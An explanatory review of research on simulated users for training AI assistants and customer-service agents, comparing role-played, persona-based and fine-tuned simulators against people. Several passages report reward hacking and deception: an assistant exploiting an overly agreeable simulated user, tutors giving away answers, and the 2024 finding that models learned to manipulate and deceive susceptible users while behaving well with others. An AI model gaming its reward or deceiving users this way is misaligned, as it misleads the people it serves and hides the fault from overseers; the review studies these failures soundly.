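Live people tested only the simplest kind of role-played user. The evidence for the other simulated users comes from WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult conversations from WildChat. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and three judge models that weren't used in training check it against a list of about 11 requirements.

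| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Wins against untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Persona | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Persona, newer 32-billion model | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned, 7 billion | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned, 14 billion | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, 32 billion | 64.8% | 75.0% |

Personas helped, but even the smallest fine-tuned user produced a better assistant than the largest role-playing one. A larger model clearly improved the fine-tuned user. Suh and colleagues report no significant gain from a larger role-playing model. In one comparison, the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter version of a newer model did beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter version 53.3% of the time (± 2.7 points), but any benefit was small. Their explanation is that writing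 more fluently doesn't make a stronger model write more like a person. A larger model that trains on real messages does get better at predicting them.

WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned user, because the benchmark and the user's training data come from the same service. The study with people avoids this problem, but it used writing tasks, where the method probably works best. On WildBench, the fine-tuned user's advantage over plain role-play was 12.9 points in creative writing but was not significant in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user.

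The assistants were also tiny by current standards, and all the conversations were in English. The researchers trained only one assistant per simulated user, so the margins of error account for differences between participants but not for random variation between training runs. Because language models gave the reward, the experiment shows how the simulated user's messages affect training, but not whether simulated users can judge an assistant.

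### Swapping the simulated users

Suh and colleagues also paired each assistant with simulated users it hadn't trained with, much as Dezfouli and colleagues swapped their adversaries' opponents in the two-option task. The last row uses a second fine-tuned user, which was trained on later conversations with newer versions of ChatGPT and was not used to train the assistants. Scores are the judges' ratings out of 100 and are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users raise any assistant's score.

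| Test user | Untrained | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with real opening | Trained with persona | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

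The first and last of the trained assistants look equally good when tested with the plain role-playing user, but are nearly 10 points apart with the second fine-tuned user. Testing only with role-play, as most earlier projects did, would have missed the difference that people later noticed.

Testing with the fine-tuned simulated users instead gave the right ranking but exaggerated the gains. Training with plain role-play added 20 points when the assistant was tested with the same simulated user and 12 when it was tested with the fine-tuned ones, but people saw no improvement. Some of those 12 points may reflect the judge models' biases, since every assistant was trained to score well with such judges. The judges' ratings and people's preferences are on different scales, so the study can't give the transfer gap as a single number.

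The difference between assistants also grew as a conversation went on. With the fine-tuned user, later turns were harder for every assistant, but scores fell faster for an assistant trained on conversations that began with a real opening and continued with role-play. With the role-playing user, scores stayed flat because its follow-up messages remained orderly and cooperative throughout.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. If $\delta_i$ measures how far the simulated user's reactions differ from a real user's at turn $i$, and no turn can earn a reward larger than $R_{\max}$, then over $H$ turns

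$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

where $J$ is the assistant's expected total reward. An early error counts for more because it affects everything that follows. If $\delta_i$ is 0.02 at every turn, the bound is 0.3 times the maximum reward per turn for a five-turn conversation and 1.1 times for ten turns. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the possible error.

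Because of distribution shift, $\delta_i$ may be much larger with a newly trained assistant than in the conversations the simulator learned from.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Suh and colleagues judged simulated users by the assistants trained against them. Zhou and colleagues compared simulated users with people directly, using τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline or shop customers. They replaced the simulated customer with 451 people, who role-played the same 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

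They then ran 31 language models as customers and scored each on a similarity index from 0 to 100. The index averages six components. Four of them compare behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives, how they clarify things, and how they react when something goes wrong. For each measured feature, such as the share of polite messages, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

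where $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ is the human rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

The fifth component compares the agent's success rate with simulated customers to its success rate with real ones, on tasks grouped by difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that simulated and real customers give. The table shows the best simulator and UserLM-8B, which learned from WildChat users much as the fine-tuned user in the previous experiment did. The human column compares the three groups of people with one another.

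| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. When the agent made mistakes, people complained, but simulated customers politely tried another approach. GPT-4o, playing a customer, changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. Most general-purpose models playing customers made the agent's job too easy. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

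*MIMESIS* reports an even larger gap. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82% to 84% of the time when three leading models played the customer, compared with 63.6% when people did. But Zhou and colleagues also measured 63.6% with people, using the older GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* took its figure from their study, some of the gap is due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

GPT-5.1 also rated the agent differently from people. For the same conversations, it gave much higher marks for seeming human and for being worth using again, but slightly lower marks for completing the task. The results of the benchmark's automatic check, which compares the final database with a correct one, often differed from people's ratings too. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. An agent could therefore train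 with perfectly realistic simulated customers and still learn from a misleading reward.

### Does looking human make a simulator useful?

UserLM-8B scored poorly, despite the fine-tuned user's success, partly because τ-bench customers must follow detailed instructions, which a model trained only to imitate WildChat users does badly. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Suh and colleagues warned that their own simulator would struggle with such tasks. Good evidence therefore supports fine-tuning on real messages for open-ended chat, but a shop or an airline would probably need to train the simulator on records of its own customers.

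A similarity score also doesn't measure how useful a simulated user is for training. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested such measures by deliberately breaking a simulated user in ten ways, such as making it pursue the wrong goal, accept broken work or favour one agent. The tasks were to make things such as web apps and games. The behavioural index from the τ-bench study, adapted to these tasks, detected none of the ten faults, and three other sets of measures each detected five or six.

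Some measures gave faulty simulated users better scores than normal ones. On every measure in a set called VISTA, a group whose simulated users were all instructed to accept broken work nearly always scored higher than the normal group. Simulated users that stopped conversations too early also looked more human on some measures, because the normal version talked for longer than people do.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own set of measures, which detected all ten faults. They designed it in response to these failures, so it needs testing on faults that someone else has chosen. They also found that the simulator that best recovered a ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the users it simulated. Newer simulators such as *OdysSim* (2026) and *MIMESIS* report scores on the τ-bench index, so developers may already be optimising for a measure with these blind spots.

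### Exploiting an agreeable user

An assistant can score well with an overly agreeable user without being helpful. Suppose the assistant gets a reward of 1 if the user accepts its answer. A quick answer is right 60% of the time. Asking a question first raises this to 90%, but the extra turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Real and simulated users accept every right answer, but real users accept 10% of wrong answers and the simulated user accepts 90%.

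| | Quick answer | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.64 | **0.81** |
| Agreeable simulated user | **0.96** | 0.89 |

Training with the simulated user teaches the assistant to stop asking questions. The reward rises while the share of correct answers falls from 90% to 60%. The tutors that learned to give away answers also exploited a weakness in their simulated student, though a different one.

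Wang and colleagues provide evidence from two tasks, editing a document with a user and helping a user solve mathematics problems. They trained a 4-billion-parameter assistant on fixed records of conversations, with an ordinary role-playing simulated user, or with a simulated user they had first calibrated on example conversations. The editing score measures overlap with a target document.

| Training | Editing score | Mathematics accuracy |
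|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Role-playing user | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated user | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the role-playing user made the assistant worse at editing. It also wrote more, about 4,000 tokens compared with 2,500 before training. Wang and colleagues blame the simulated user for accepting flawed work and revealing the answer. But the reward depended on the final document, so the assistant gained nothing from acceptance alone. Leaks are a likelier cause, because the simulated user could see the target text, and an assistant that relied on being told it would do badly with a user who revealed less. The same kind of simulated user helped in mathematics, so a flawed simulator isn't always harmful.

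A simulated user can also be too predictable. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents with the same language model playing the user at two levels of temperature, the setting that controls how random its wording is. The agent trained with the nearly deterministic user earned higher rewards in training, but its performance declined more than the other agent's when a different model played the user.

In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly show the manipulation.

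Later work has approached that risk in different ways. Suh and colleagues, who cite the 2024 result, took the reward from separate judges and tested with different ones. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, went back to taking the reward from the simulated user, but trained it to be a more realistic critic. Before each message, their simulator writes a hidden assessment of the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. Assistants trained on these ratings did about as well as those trained with an external judge, and training took less than half as much computing.

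The simulator learned from about 130,000 WildChat conversations. WildChat users didn't record such assessments, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversations. By its count, people criticised the assistant in 14% of turns and praised it in only 1%, so a simulator that learns from these assessments should at least be less effusive than a role-playing model. On unseen conversations, the largest simulator's ratings, which serve as the reward, had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the inferred ones, only slightly better than the 0.42 for an untrained model of the same size. Even a simulator that is right on average could have a few weaknesses for an assistant to exploit, as the susceptible 2% showed.

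### Realigning the simulator

Wang and colleagues calibrated their simulated user on example conversations once, before training, then froze it. A much larger language model played the user in those conversations, although Wang and colleagues describe them as human behaviour. The improvement therefore shows that a small simulator can benefit from imitating a better one. No people took part in the comparison, and the result doesn't establish that the calibrated user was closer to people.

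*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises the simulated user during training. A coding agent reads the conversations and training statistics, looks for problems such as a simulated user that reveals information too early, and edits the system while it runs. The simulated user is easy to edit because part of it is a set of explicit rules. These rules generate the user's response with probability $\epsilon$, and a language model generates it otherwise. The coding agent can change the rules, the language model's persona and $\epsilon$.

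This method beat the strongest earlier one by about 15% across three benchmarks. But the coding agent could also change the rewards and training settings, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of a better simulated user. The benchmarks use simulated users too. Making a simulated user more instructive for the assistant can make it less like a person. For example, a user who always explains exactly what went wrong would speed up learning but would be unlike most customers.

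Realigning a simulator to people requires new conversations with them. Suh and colleagues suggest periodically deploying the trained assistant, recording people's responses and retraining the simulated user on them. They also suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only the next few turns. This gives errors less time to build up, but an assistant that looks only one or two turns ahead may never learn that an early question helps later in the conversation.

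Records from a deployed assistant can also miss changes in how users respond. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) analyses systems that recalibrate a simulator using only the outcomes of the actions their policy takes. Those outcomes can't show whether the effect of an action the policy doesn't take has changed. For instance, if an assistant has stopped asking questions, its records won't show that users have become more willing to answer them. Developers would have to make it ask some questions anyway to find out.

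A more direct check is to test the simulator on the trained system's own output. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for a simulator that predicts whether people who read an explanation will label something as the work of an AI or a human. The simulator had learned from people's reactions to ordinary explanations. After using it in training, the researchers compared its predictions with people's decisions in 11,774 trials that used explanations from four trained systems. Few chat studies include such a test, although it measures the simulator's errors on the output where training may have exploited them.

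### Less cooperative personas

Telling a model to behave more like a real customer can make the simulation worse. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona based on their own findings and tested it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features of the simulated user's behavior became more like people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates became less realistic.

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, searched automatically for personas for simulated customers. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates personas, and the researchers kept versions whose conversations resembled human ones on 19 features and covered a similar range of behaviour. The successful programs gave very concrete instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one question at a time. In a blind test, people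 judged the resulting customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the ordinary simulator.

The researchers then fine-tuned one agent on successful conversations with the ordinary simulator and another on a mixture that included conversations with the new personas. Both agents learned by imitating good conversations rather than by reinforcement learning. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the second agent completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the first. Its rate of unwanted actions was also lower, at 10.2% compared with 18.6%.

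The paper describes the first result as a 23% improvement, but that is relative to 29.5%, so the absolute gain is 7 percentage points. If the two agents had about equal numbers of chats, that is little more than one standard error, and chance could easily explain it. The drop in unwanted actions is somewhat stronger evidence. The interface also limited how freely people behaved, because it revealed their task piece by piece and suggested what they might do next. Still, this is one of the few tests in which people chatted with agents trained with more difficult simulated users, and the results favor those agents.

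### Training the simulator with feedback

Another way to improve a simulated user is to train it by reinforcement learning, but a score alone doesn't show what was unrealistic about a message. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, have a judge model write a critique in addition to a score. The simulator tries again after seeing the critique, and training uses both attempts so that it gradually learns to do without the critique.

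On ten tests of human-like behaviour, the average score of the 8-billion-parameter model Ditto rose from 0.533 to 0.726. Training on scores alone, without critiques, reached 0.678, so the critiques accounted for about a quarter of the gain. The improvement looks smaller on a broader set of tests that *MIMESIS* reports, where Ditto scored 53.9 and the model it started from scored 49.7. A language model can learn to produce what a particular judge considers human, and other tests won't necessarily score the same behaviour highly.

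*MIMESIS* also trains agents with its improved simulator, which reproduces 13 awkward habits that users show in real conversations, such as hiding what they really want, adding new demands or refusing to clarify. The paper compares an agent trained with this 9-billion-parameter simulator to one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, testing both with nine other simulated users. The agent trained with the *MIMESIS* simulator did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. Its lead ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

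In a second improvement, a coaching model turned the simulator's private thoughts into short notes on how each reply could have been better. Training then gave more weight to the words that the agent would have been more likely to use with the note in its input. This raised the average to 31.1. The finished agent receives neither the notes nor the thoughts.

The agent won with nine unfamiliar simulated users, so it probably had not just learned the quirks of one simulator. But all nine were language models and may share faults that the agent could exploit, such as excessive patience. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, one assistant gained 12 points with unfamiliar simulators, yet people found it no better than the untrained one. Tests like these are good for rejecting assistants that depend on one simulated user, but a lead of 3 points could still disappear with people.

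### Equations instead of simulated users

Much of this also applies to cognitive models, including the need to test with other models and with people. A designer can easily vary the partners by drawing learning rates or degrees of loss aversion from the range researchers have measured, much as the persona programs draw different customers.

Collecting more data helps a theory with two parameters less than it helps fine-tuned simulated users, because the theory stops improving once the data have determined both parameters. Any remaining error comes from the theory itself. The fine-tuned users improved as the underlying model grew, and could improve further with more conversations.

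Equations may be easier to inspect and correct than language models. In the agreeable-user example, the fault was a single number, the user's chance of accepting a wrong answer. If that number were a parameter, researchers could measure it in people and change it from 90% to 10% without affecting anything else. In a language model, the same tendency depends on millions of weights and the wording of the instructions. The persona that lowered GPT-5-mini's score shows how correcting one habit can disturb others.

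An equation like this can predict whether a user will accept an answer, but not what they will write if they refuse. Even Centaur, with its 160 experiments, learned to predict choices in laboratory tasks, not to chat. A designer could let an equation decide when the simulated user accepts, objects or gives up, and have a language model write the message. Cai and colleagues already combine rules with a language model, though their rules come from a coding agent instead of psychology. A simulated user built this way would still need testing with people, because the language model might phrase objections so politely that the assistant learns to ignore them.
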